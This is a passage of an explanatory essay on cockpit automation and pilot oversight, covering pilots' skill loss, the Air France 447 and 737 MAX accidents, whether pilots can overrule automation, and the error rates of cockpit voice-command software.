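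The thinking that goes with hand-flying had suffered more. When the pilots had to navigate with older radio beacons, only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Nearly all could still tune the radios. They made the serious errors when they didn't go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

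The researchers then secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | What happened to the flight | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left the assigned altitude | 81% |
| Wrong heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% left the assigned heading | 56% |
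| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. They had what Endsley calls the first level of situation awareness but struggled with the second, understanding what the facts meant together. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they practised such problems in their airline's training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

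The experiment had no earlier test scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or whether automation was the cause. The researchers also told the other pilot not to point anything out, which removed a normal safeguard.

The results may be too optimistic about younger pilots. All 16 pilots in the study had learned to fly on basic instruments before they came to depend on automation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Casner and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not apply if airlines start to train pilots with less hand-flying.

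### Air France 447

A real crew had lost its airspeed readings five years before that study appeared. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had just left for his rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight-control computers dropped their protection against a stall because the readings were no longer reliable.

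The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed until it stalled. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft then fell with its nose high, at times by more than 10,000 feet a minute. At one point the pilot flying said he had the impression they were going extremely fast. The airspeed probes had started working again within about a minute, and the captain returned about half a minute later, but the BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

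Bainbridge's argument fits much of this. The co-pilots had to take over suddenly from a machine that had been flying smoothly, and they had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. But the equipment also misled them. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated such readings as invalid. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The flight director also kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times directed the pilot to raise the nose.

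The accident shows that having two pilots at the controls isn't always enough. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so it doesn't follow that most airline pilots would have failed.

### What pilots think about while the computer flies

Pilots are supposed to follow the computer's navigation closely, which should keep their own skills fresh. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) tested whether pilots follow it closely. As 18 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York, an experimenter asked them every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly, or something else.

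Pilots reported planning ahead and similar thoughts 56 per cent of the time when the computer managed the descent, compared with 29 per cent when they managed more of it themselves. Supporters of automation had promised this increase. Unrelated thoughts were about as common either way, at 18 and 21 per cent.

Whether the flight was going well did make a difference. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time when they were on course to meet the required altitudes and speeds, and 7 per cent when they weren't. The comparison between levels of automation is weaker, because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. But if pilots' minds wander when things go well, more reliable automation will give pilots more opportunity to think about something else.

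In the study of flying skills, pilots who had more thoughts unrelated to the flight also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This correlation doesn't show whether letting the mind wander causes skills to fade or whether some people are less attentive in general.

### How much automation is too much?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. As automation did more, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work, but they lost situation awareness and performed worse after a failure. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

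Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the trade-off in realistic simulations with professional nuclear plant operators and didn't find it. Onnasch and her co-authors replied that those experiments hadn't properly tested their claim. So the trade-off is plausible for cockpits but not certain.

If it does apply, it matters a lot for the new assistants, because the boundary is close to EASA's line between Level 1A, which includes document search, and Level 1B, which includes recommendations. Older automation mostly took over hand-flying, which pilots seem to retain fairly well, but AI assistants would take over diagnosis, navigation and planning, which pilots seem to lose sooner.

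Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people in other kinds of work who have to approve an AI agent's steps one after another stop paying close attention to them and lose the skills they need to judge them. Their paper draws on earlier research, much of it about programmers and writers, and reports no new experiment with pilots. But a pilot who says "Authorize" before every turn has a similar task.

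### Why accident rates don't settle it

Automation has made many parts of flying easier. Casner and Schooler cite several studies in which it reduced pilots' workload, at least in some phases of flight. Airline travel has also become much safer as automation has spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' chance of being killed each time they boarded a flight was about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The chance was about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977.

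This trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation. Over the same decades, airlines got more reliable engines, terrain and collision warnings, better simulators, and training that taught crews to speak up. Regulators learned from each accident, and airlines began to analyse data from ordinary flights. These changes often arrived together, so comparing old aircraft with new ones can't separate their effects.

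The trend also doesn't refute Bainbridge. Suppose pilots once had to rescue the aircraft on 100 flights in every million and failed 2 per cent of the time, causing two accidents per million flights. If automation cut the number of rescues to 10, and lack of practice raised the failure rate to 6 per cent, there would be 0.6 accidents per million. Accidents would fall by 70 per cent even though pilots had become three times as likely to fail when needed. Airlines would be right to keep the automation but would still have good reason to improve the training.

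### What might help

Pilots need the right kind of practice to keep their skills. Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. Pilots also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults without help, which they could do on fairly simple computer-based simulators. Bainbridge thought training should teach general strategies, because pilots can't rehearse unforeseen failures.

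Handing work back to the pilot from time to time might help with attention as well as skill. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between people and software every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people took over again. This is encouraging, but ten minutes is far shorter than the years a pilot might spend away from a task. Airlines also couldn't get the same benefit by making their equipment fail more often because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators would stop trusting it.

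One recent experiment suggests that teaching pilots how an AI assistant works could backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested faulty English. Participants who had watched a video about how the assistant worked produced letters with more errors than those who had only learned how to use it. The researchers suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. However, their trial run with eight people had suggested the opposite, and none of this involved trained pilots. The result is a reason to test pilots' training on AI before relying on it, but not to withhold that training.

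Another approach is to monitor the pilot's attention. Air-Guardian, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tracks a pilot's eyes and assists when attention wavers. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* quotes a June 2026 Forbes article reporting that the system reduced flight risk and improved navigation in tests. Without the size of the improvement or details of the tests, it is hard to judge how the system would perform in an airliner.

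Eye tracking can also miss inattention, because a pilot can look straight at a display while thinking about something else. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to log readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. If Air-Guardian worked well, pilots might come to rely on it to catch their lapses, which would recreate the original problem.

### A study that could settle it

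A convincing study would follow airline pilots for at least two years. It would randomly assign them to fly with an AI assistant all the time, to fly with one but regularly switch it off, or to fly without one. Every pilot would take a simulator test at the start and end of the study, with unexpected failures that the assistant didn't announce. A failure can surprise a pilot only once, so the two tests would need different failures of similar difficulty. Researchers would record whether pilots noticed each failure, understood it and kept the aircraft safe.

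The study would need about 80 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in correct diagnoses from 80 to 60 per cent. That is 240 pilots in total, 15 times as many as Casner and colleagues tested. The study would also need records from ordinary flights, because an assistant that slightly weakened pilots' skills could still be worth having if it prevented enough errors.

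If pilots who always used the assistant did as well in the final test as those who never had it, Bainbridge's argument would be much weaker for this kind of automation. If they did worse but pilots who regularly switched it off did not, switching it off regularly would be a cheap remedy for airlines. The study would be easiest to run before assistants become standard equipment, while many pilots still fly without one.

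## Whether pilots can really overrule the automation

The value of a right to overrule the automation depends on what a pilot can know and do in the time available. The Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes killed 346 people, even though every 737 MAX had two switches, within reach of both pilots, that could stop the software behind the crashes.

To overrule a machine, a pilot has to get through five steps:

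1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Identify the cause, or at least the system to stop.
3. Know the remedy.
4. Have the authority to apply it. The software has to accept the pilot's command, and the pilot has to be strong enough to move the controls.
5. Finish before the aircraft is beyond recovery.

The override fails if any one of these five steps fails. If a pilot had a 95 per cent chance of completing each step after completing the one before, the override would succeed about 77 per cent of the time.

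### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack is high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software was also meant to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety investigators' final report on Lion Air Flight 610.

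MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, the software pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots adjust the same surface to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. Pressing the electric trim switch on either control wheel stopped or reversed MCAS, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

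The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The Lion Air aircraft's left sensor was a replacement that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.

### What Boeing and the regulators assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind the company's assessment: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and oppose it with the normal controls; this wouldn't take exceptional skill or strength; they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column; and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to KNKT, the assumed response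 time was three seconds.

There was a reasonable case for all this. Every airliner depends on its crew to handle some failures, and a designer who could never count on a pilot's response would have to add backup systems that can fail in their own ways. A stabiliser that moves by itself seems hard to miss, because a large wheel beside each pilot's knee spins and the column gets heavy. 737 pilots had already memorised a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, which works whatever the cause. They hold the column firmly, flip the two cutout switches, and trim by hand with the wheel. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, since the pilot would trim each of them out.

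After the crashes, Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and use this long-standing procedure (Koenig and Krisher, *Safety board*). Its one good piece of evidence was that a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before the Lion Air crash, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

The assumptions also affected the design. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major," the second-mildest of four categories. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a failure in the next category, "hazardous," may occur only once in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. Under the milder category, Boeing also didn't have to do analyses that could have exposed the reliance on one sensor. The pilots' ability to overrule MCAS was therefore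 part of the justification for giving it so little protection against false data. Nobody had to estimate how often pilots would fail to overrule it, because the certification analysis didn't include human error in its probabilities.

### Three crews with the same fault

All three crews noticed that something was wrong. The captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, faster than Boeing had assumed, but his quick reaction was not enough to overrule it.

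Identifying the cause was much harder. From liftoff, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column noisily to warn of a stall. The pilots also got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. KNKT thinks the noise may have hidden the sound of the trim wheel. The fault also looked different from an ordinary runaway, in which the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS stopped after about ten seconds, the pilots could trim the nose back up, and MCAS then stayed inactive for five seconds.

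Boeing's certified design included an alert that would have helped by warning pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But a software error had disabled the alert on aircraft without an optional angle-of-attack display, and Lion Air hadn't chosen that option. Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service, decided it wasn't a safety issue, and left the fix for a later software update.

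Boeing's simulator tests couldn't have revealed how confusing the cockpit would be, because engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the column get heavy, but had no stick shaker or conflicting instruments to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

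KNKT and the NTSB differ somewhat on how severe the simulated movements were. Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement and later raised the limit to 2.5. KNKT says the simulator tests never included the full 2.5 degrees, but the NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and left its category the same.

The Lion Air pilots also had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background, that crews shouldn't encounter it in normal flight, and that the response to a fault was unchanged. This reasoning was flawed because the fault didn't look the same as before. The captain who landed safely used the right switches, but afterwards he reported that the speed trim system,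 which he knew about, had been running in the wrong direction.

That captain also had advantages. An engineer had told him about the new sensor, and an off-duty pilot sitting in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving. He then cut off the electric trim, restored it a few minutes later as a test, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it off again. But he didn't mention the switches or the stick shaker in his maintenance report, so the next morning's crew didn't learn what he had found.

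### The time budget

An override works only if the time to notice, identify and remedy the fault is shorter than the time the aircraft remains recoverable. The NTSB and KNKT figures give both sides of that comparison:

| What happened | Time |
|---|---|
| Response assumed in certification | 3 seconds |
| Lion Air 610 captain's first pull on the column | Under 2 seconds |
| One full MCAS input | 9 to 10 seconds |
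| Pause after a pilot trimmed | 5 seconds |
| Two full MCAS inputs with almost no correction | About 21 seconds |
| Previous Lion Air crew's use of the cutout switches | 3 minutes 40 seconds, after 12 activations |

The 21 seconds is a worst case. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it took a little over nine seconds to reach its limit of 2.5 degrees. If the pilot then pressed the trim switch only briefly, MCAS would start again after five seconds and use up the remaining 1.7 degrees of nose-down travel in about six seconds. A pilot who never touched the trim switch would have faced only one MCAS input, because trimming reset the system.

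The previous crew needed more than ten times as long as this worst case. They had that time because they kept trimming the nose back up. The captain of Lion Air 610 did the same as the automation made more than 20 nose-down inputs in about six minutes. The pauses between inputs totaled more than 100 seconds, but none lasted more than five seconds. Meanwhile, a controller who didn't know it was an emergency gave his crew eight heading changes.

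The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming he had been doing. The next MCAS input moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer restored it only to 3.6. The inputs accumulated until the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow, and the aircraft was still descending. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have interrupted the nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled that interruption while MCAS was operating, because MCAS was supposed to act in situations where a pilot might be pulling back.

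### Finding the switches too late

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew more than the Lion Air crew, because after the Lion Air crash the FAA had ordered the flight manual updated with a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and with instructions to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on the Ethiopian aircraft jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain started trimming three seconds later but only partly corrected it, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. He countered that input, and the crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

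The crew had found the remedy after two activations, compared with 12 on the Lion Air flight that landed. This suggests the warning helped, though it's only one case. But the switches also cut off the pilots' own electric trim, and the nose was still too heavy. The crew now had to turn the trim wheel by hand, but this wasn't working. The thrust had stayed at its take-off setting, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. As an aircraft speeds up, the air loads on the stabiliser make the wheel harder to turn.

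The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so somebody had probably switched the power back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later. The crew could have used the electric trim to relieve the force before switching it off. The FAA's directive mentioned this, but only as an option.

Investigators disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. Flightradar24 notes that the Ethiopian report lists only MCAS activation as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. It accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but thought the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures properly. KNKT also found that the Lion Air first officer didn't know the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and that his training records showed earlier difficulty handling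 the aircraft.

These criticisms may all be fair, but they don't justify the assumptions behind the design. A manufacturer needs to know how many ordinary crews will recover, including crews that are tired or have a weak first officer. Of the three crews known to have faced this fault, one survived. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would."

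### When more sensors weren't enough

Using more than one sensor would have prevented both MAX accidents, but it doesn't always keep false data from reaching the controls. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief bursts of false values. The flight-control computers compared the units and ignored a spike in the angle of attack for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept another spike as real if it arrived just as that period ended.

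The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pitched the nose down, throwing people against the ceiling. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. He later told investigators that the aircraft seemed not to respond at first, but then did. It lost about 650 feet, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, but the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia and everyone survived.

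The crew noticed the problem immediately but couldn't identify it, and they had no procedure for it. For a moment the captain also couldn't override the false commands. The flight survived because those commands were short and the aircraft was seven miles up. The same pitch-down just after take-off could have been fatal. Airbus later changed the software so that spikes with this timing wouldn't have the same effect.

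### Fighting the autopilot

The pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 knew which mode was causing the trouble but couldn't get out of it. On 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which adds power and makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. The crew then engaged the autopilots with the mode still active, while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to continue the descent.

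Pushing the wheel moved the elevator to lower the nose. The autopilot responded by moving the much larger stabiliser almost to its limit in the nose-up direction. At that height and in that mode, pushing the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot, though a button on the wheel would have. When the crew gave up on the landing and power increased, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash, less than two minutes after the first officer's slip, killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

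Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the column in this mode, but China Airlines hadn't yet installed it on this aircraft. People under stress instinctively push or pull against a machine that is taking them the wrong way, and a good override, like this modification, responds to that force. On both the A300 and the MAX, pilots who used the column to resist the nose's movement were moving the smaller control surface, while the automation moved the larger one.

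### What changed after the MAX crashes

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Under the redesign Boeing described in 2019, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't counter it with the column. The FAA approved the aircraft's return in November 2020, with a working sensor-disagreement alert, revised procedures and compulsory simulator training.

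These changes are better than telling pilots to react faster. Comparing the sensors prevents most of the false activations that a pilot would have to overrule. If one still occurs, the pilot can hold the nose up while working out what is wrong, so the five-second cycle no longer matters. The redesign did less to reduce competing alerts. A single bad sensor can still set off a false stick shaker, so European regulators explicitly allowed crews to silence it.

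In December 2020 Congress changed how the FAA certifies aircraft by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA had delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, and KNKT found that FAA specialists may not have known that MCAS had become more powerful. Manufacturers must now tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how it might fail. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review and validate the assumptions about how people will respond.

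The Act also required that, starting two years later, new airliner types have alerting systems that help crews decide what to deal with first. Boeing hadn't finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them. One argument for the exemption was that pilots who move between versions of the MAX benefit from having the same alerts in each. Congress also required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Still, the MAX will keep the older alerting system, even though competing alerts were one of the main problems in both crashes.

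A law that tells the FAA to validate assumptions works only if the agency has a good way to validate them. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop such methods and build them into certification.

### Humans in the loop in name only

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without showing what the human contributes. They draw on the technology-policy researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make things worse by giving an agency an excuse to adopt a flawed algorithm and somebody else to blame when it fails. Boeing's assessment of MCAS closely matches the first part of Green's argument,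 because the pilots' expected response helped to justify a design that relied on one sensor.

Wilson and colleagues also cite Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors' review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that improving an AI model may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, because a team can do worse than its AI would alone and still do better than it did with an older AI. The comparison is also weak evidence about rare faults, where the human is there in case the machine is badly wrong.

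The charge would be unfair to pilots' oversight in general. Pilots manage malfunctions on thousands of flights for every one that crashes, and the Qantas captain did regain control of his aircraft. Pilots also get continuous feedback on the effects of their commands, which people reviewing an algorithm's decisions about loans or benefits rarely get. So it makes more sense to ask whether a pilot can overrule a particular function than whether there is a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues suggest examining what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect, which is close to the five steps.

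### How to test an override

A useful test would reproduce the underlying fault and all its effects. For MCAS, the simulator would have needed a false sensor reading, so that pilots had to deal with the stick shaker, the conflicting instruments and the radio as well as the heavy column. The pilots should be ordinary airline crews who don't know what is coming. Test pilots can try to imitate an average crew, but they usually know far more about the aircraft.

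The test should continue until the aircraft is stable, with researchers timing each step. A test that stopped after the pilot's first reaction would have passed the Lion Air captain. The test should also cover the conditions in which pilots have the least control authority, such as high speed with the aircraft already far out of trim, and let the fault repeat as often as it could in service. Because an override that is too easy to use can also cause accidents, some runs should have no fault, so that researchers can count how often pilots switch off automation that is working correctly.

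The more often pilots need the override, the more reliable it has to be. Regulators generally want catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours. According to KNKT, Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying, or about one per 10 million hours. At that rate, if every failed override led to a crash, pilots would have to succeed at least 99 per cent of the time. As with Autoland, showing that would take 299 successes in a row, which is expensive but possible.

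A "major" classification allows one fault in 100,000 hours. At that rate, pilots could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. By the same calculation, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 consecutive successes. No manufacturer will run that many surprise tests, so engineers would have to make the fault rarer or less harmful instead of relying on the crew.

A version of this test for an AI assistant would need to include advice that is wrong but plausible. When MCAS malfunctioned, the control column became heavy within seconds. If an assistant recommends an unsuitable diversion airport or misreads a procedure, pilots get no such cue, so they could fail at the first step, noticing the error, and have no reason to attempt the others.

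## What voice command adds to and takes from a pilot's control

When a pilot turns the altitude knob to 5,000 feet, the number appears in the window above it. If the pilot instead says "descend to five thousand," software has to turn the sound into words and the words into an instruction, and it can get either step wrong. But speaking lets the pilot keep both hands on the controls and keep looking outside. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on how often the software is wrong and what a wrong command can do before somebody notices.

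### From microphone to action

Suppose a pilot presses a button and says, "Turn left, heading zero six zero." The microphone also picks up engine and wind noise, so the software first tries to clean up the sound. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for training air traffic controllers, whose software filters out low-pitched rumble, suppresses other noise and trims the silence before and after the speech. It trims the silence because its speech recogniser, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, tends to produce words nobody said when a recording contains silence. But cleaning can also distort the speech, and *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which it made recognition worse.

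Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and it often confuses words that sound alike. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken commands for a group of drones. The recogniser wrote "too" for "two" and "read" for "red," and it once turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person."

The next stage, interpretation, extracts an action and its details from the text. Ameri and colleagues used a small language model, which could correct some errors from context, such as reading "drone too" as "drone two." But the model had trouble with phrases like "stop what you are doing." That could mean "suspend," which leaves a drone hovering, or "abort," which ends its mission.

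Before acting, the software can check whether the command makes sense and ask for confirmation. In the drone system, the language model gives each command a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system is designed to carry out commands with high scores, ask the operator to confirm those with middling scores, and ask for a repeat of those with low scores. The score drops by at least 0.1 if the model had to repair the text.

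This check works better on garbled commands than on plausible but wrong ones. If the recogniser turns "zero six zero" into "zero five zero," the result is still a valid heading, so the check finds nothing to repair. Catching the error takes someone who knows what the pilot meant, or a comparison with the controller's instruction.

A command that the software understands correctly can still leave out details needed to execute it. "Descend to five thousand" doesn't specify a descent mode, so a designer has to decide whether the software should choose one or ask the pilot.

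### Fighters first, then light aircraft

The designers of the Eurofighter Typhoon made recognition easier by limiting what the pilot could say. According to FlightGlobal, its voice system recognises up to 200 words, only 25 of which can be active at a time, and the target was to recognise more than 95 per cent in the cockpit. Each pilot trains the system to their voice on the ground. Air & Space Magazine's *Under the Eurofighter's Hood* explains that pilots can use it to change radar settings, displays and radio frequencies, but not to lower the wheels or release a bomb. AIN (2007) reported that they can choose a weapon by voice but have to press a button to fire it.

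Rockwell Collins, an American avionics company, demonstrated a civil version in 2014. FlightGlobal reported that the system picked up speech only while the pilot held down a button on the control stick. *Rockwell Collins Rapidly Advancing Cockpit Voice Recognition Technology* (Bellamy, 2014) says that a synthetic voice repeated the command and the display showed it before the pilot accepted or rejected it. A misheard heading would therefore have no effect unless the pilot approved it.

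Geoff Shapiro, a human-factors engineer at the company, told Bellamy that the remaining obstacle was acceptance, not technology. That was optimistic. Aerospace America's *Voice-controlled cockpits would have advantages* reported that the company still had to show that its software could handle different tones, cadences and accents. Nine years after the demonstration, the company's successor, Collins Aerospace, declined to share any plans for voice command in its cockpits, according to AIN's *Companies Answer the Call for Onboard Voice Command* (2023).

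Garmin's Telligence system had reached the market by then, as part of a 2016 software upgrade. AIN calls it the first certified voice command in a cockpit. After pressing a button on the control yoke, a pilot can tune radios, open charts or ask for flight information by voice. The system leaves flying the aircraft to the pilot or autopilot, so most of its mistakes should be easy to correct.

Honeywell wants pilots to be able to speak more naturally. Avionics Today's *Honeywell Tests Flight Deck Voice Recognition* (2015) reported that the company was flight-testing voice commands on an Embraer 170. In 2023, Honeywell told AIN that the voice system for its newer Anthem cockpit got "about 90 percent or better" of commands right, even in loud noise. That is the company's own figure, and it could still mean that the system got one command in ten wrong. Because aircraft makers had delayed Anthem,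 Honeywell planned to start with a simpler voice system on its existing cockpits, for tasks such as tuning a radio or zooming in on a map.

The most ambitious of these projects was VOICI, an EU-funded assistant meant to follow everything the crew said to each other and to controllers. CORDIS's *Speech recognition and AI help take the pressure off aircrew* reports that it ran without an internet connection, though an assistant that always listens raises privacy problems wherever its data is stored. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinated the project, reports a word error rate of 5 per cent in cruise, usually the calmest part of a flight. The researchers measured this in a mock-up of a Dassault Falcon 2000 cockpit, using noise recorded on a real flight. They found that a headset microphone worked better than an array of microphones around the cockpit. The project ended in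 2020 with a proof of concept.

### How often the software is wrong

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, missed or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Added words count, so the rate can exceed 100 per cent.

Little has been published on how well software transcribes pilots talking to each other. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling, 2025) used 85 minutes of recordings from a cockpit simulator and 130 minutes of interviews with pilots, in a mix of German and English. A large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 68 per cent. Some errors were trivial, such as "take off" for "takeoff," and ignoring these cut the rate to 52 per cent. Training the software on most of the recordings cut the rate to 26 per cent on the rest, which the researchers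 still considered "not suitable for reliable deployment."

Two studies from the Singapore air force's research group found a similar pattern in air traffic control speech:

| Speech tested | General recogniser | Tuned on other air traffic speech | Tuned on similar speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit crews and pilot interviews (Nareddy and colleagues) | 52% | Not tested | 26% |
| Southeast Asian accents (Wee and colleagues) | 93–123% | 55–70% | 10–12% |
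| Singaporean accents (Chew and colleagues) | 79–108% | 41–51% | 23% |

The last figure is uncertain because Chew and colleagues give 23.45 per cent in their abstract but 14.45 per cent in their results table. Software can do much better on a narrow task. DLR's *A mutual understanding* describes a system that recognised over 97 per cent of words in apron radio traffic at Frankfurt Airport.

It's hard to tell from these word error rates how often software would get a command wrong. If it has a 95 per cent chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it will get every word of a five-word command right only 77 per cent of the time. It may not need every word to understand the command, though. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested 250 radio calls and found that software could usually identify the speaker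 and what they intended despite fairly high word error rates. But a single wrong digit may send an aircraft to the wrong altitude while barely changing the error rate.

In tests by Ameri and colleagues, the best system identified the intended action 91.5 per cent of the time in clean audio and 84.6 per cent in noise. It got both the action and the drone right only 70 per cent of the time in clean audio and 63 per cent in noise. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a cockpit, because the researchers used synthetic voices, some of them hard even for people to understand, and deliberately left the drone's name out of some commands. Still, the drop in accuracy with noise suggests that results from a quiet room may overstate how well a system would work in a cockpit.

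### Whose voice the software understands

The Southeast Asian results also show that recognisers make more errors with speakers unlike those they were trained on. Recognisers tuned on mostly Western-accented air traffic speech got 55 to 70 per cent of words wrong on the Southeast Asian recordings. When Wee and colleagues trained their own versions on 37 hours of local speech, the error rate fell to about 10 per cent, but it was 41 to 57 per cent when those versions were tested on two datasets from elsewhere.

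In the drone experiment, speakers with American and Canadian accents got good results before any correction for pronunciation, while those with Indian and South African accents got worse ones. The correction helped every group, and often helped the weaker ones most. The experiment had only 14 voices for 11 accents, so the results can't separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual voice. The German cockpit recordings can't show how well the software would work for women, because all the speakers were middle-aged men.

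Voice-command software that makes more errors with some pilots than with others is unfair as well as unsafe. A pilot whose speech it often misrecognizes has to repeat commands and check more carefully, and gets less of the help the equipment is supposed to provide. A colleague whose accent it recognizes more reliably may look more competent for reasons unrelated to flying.

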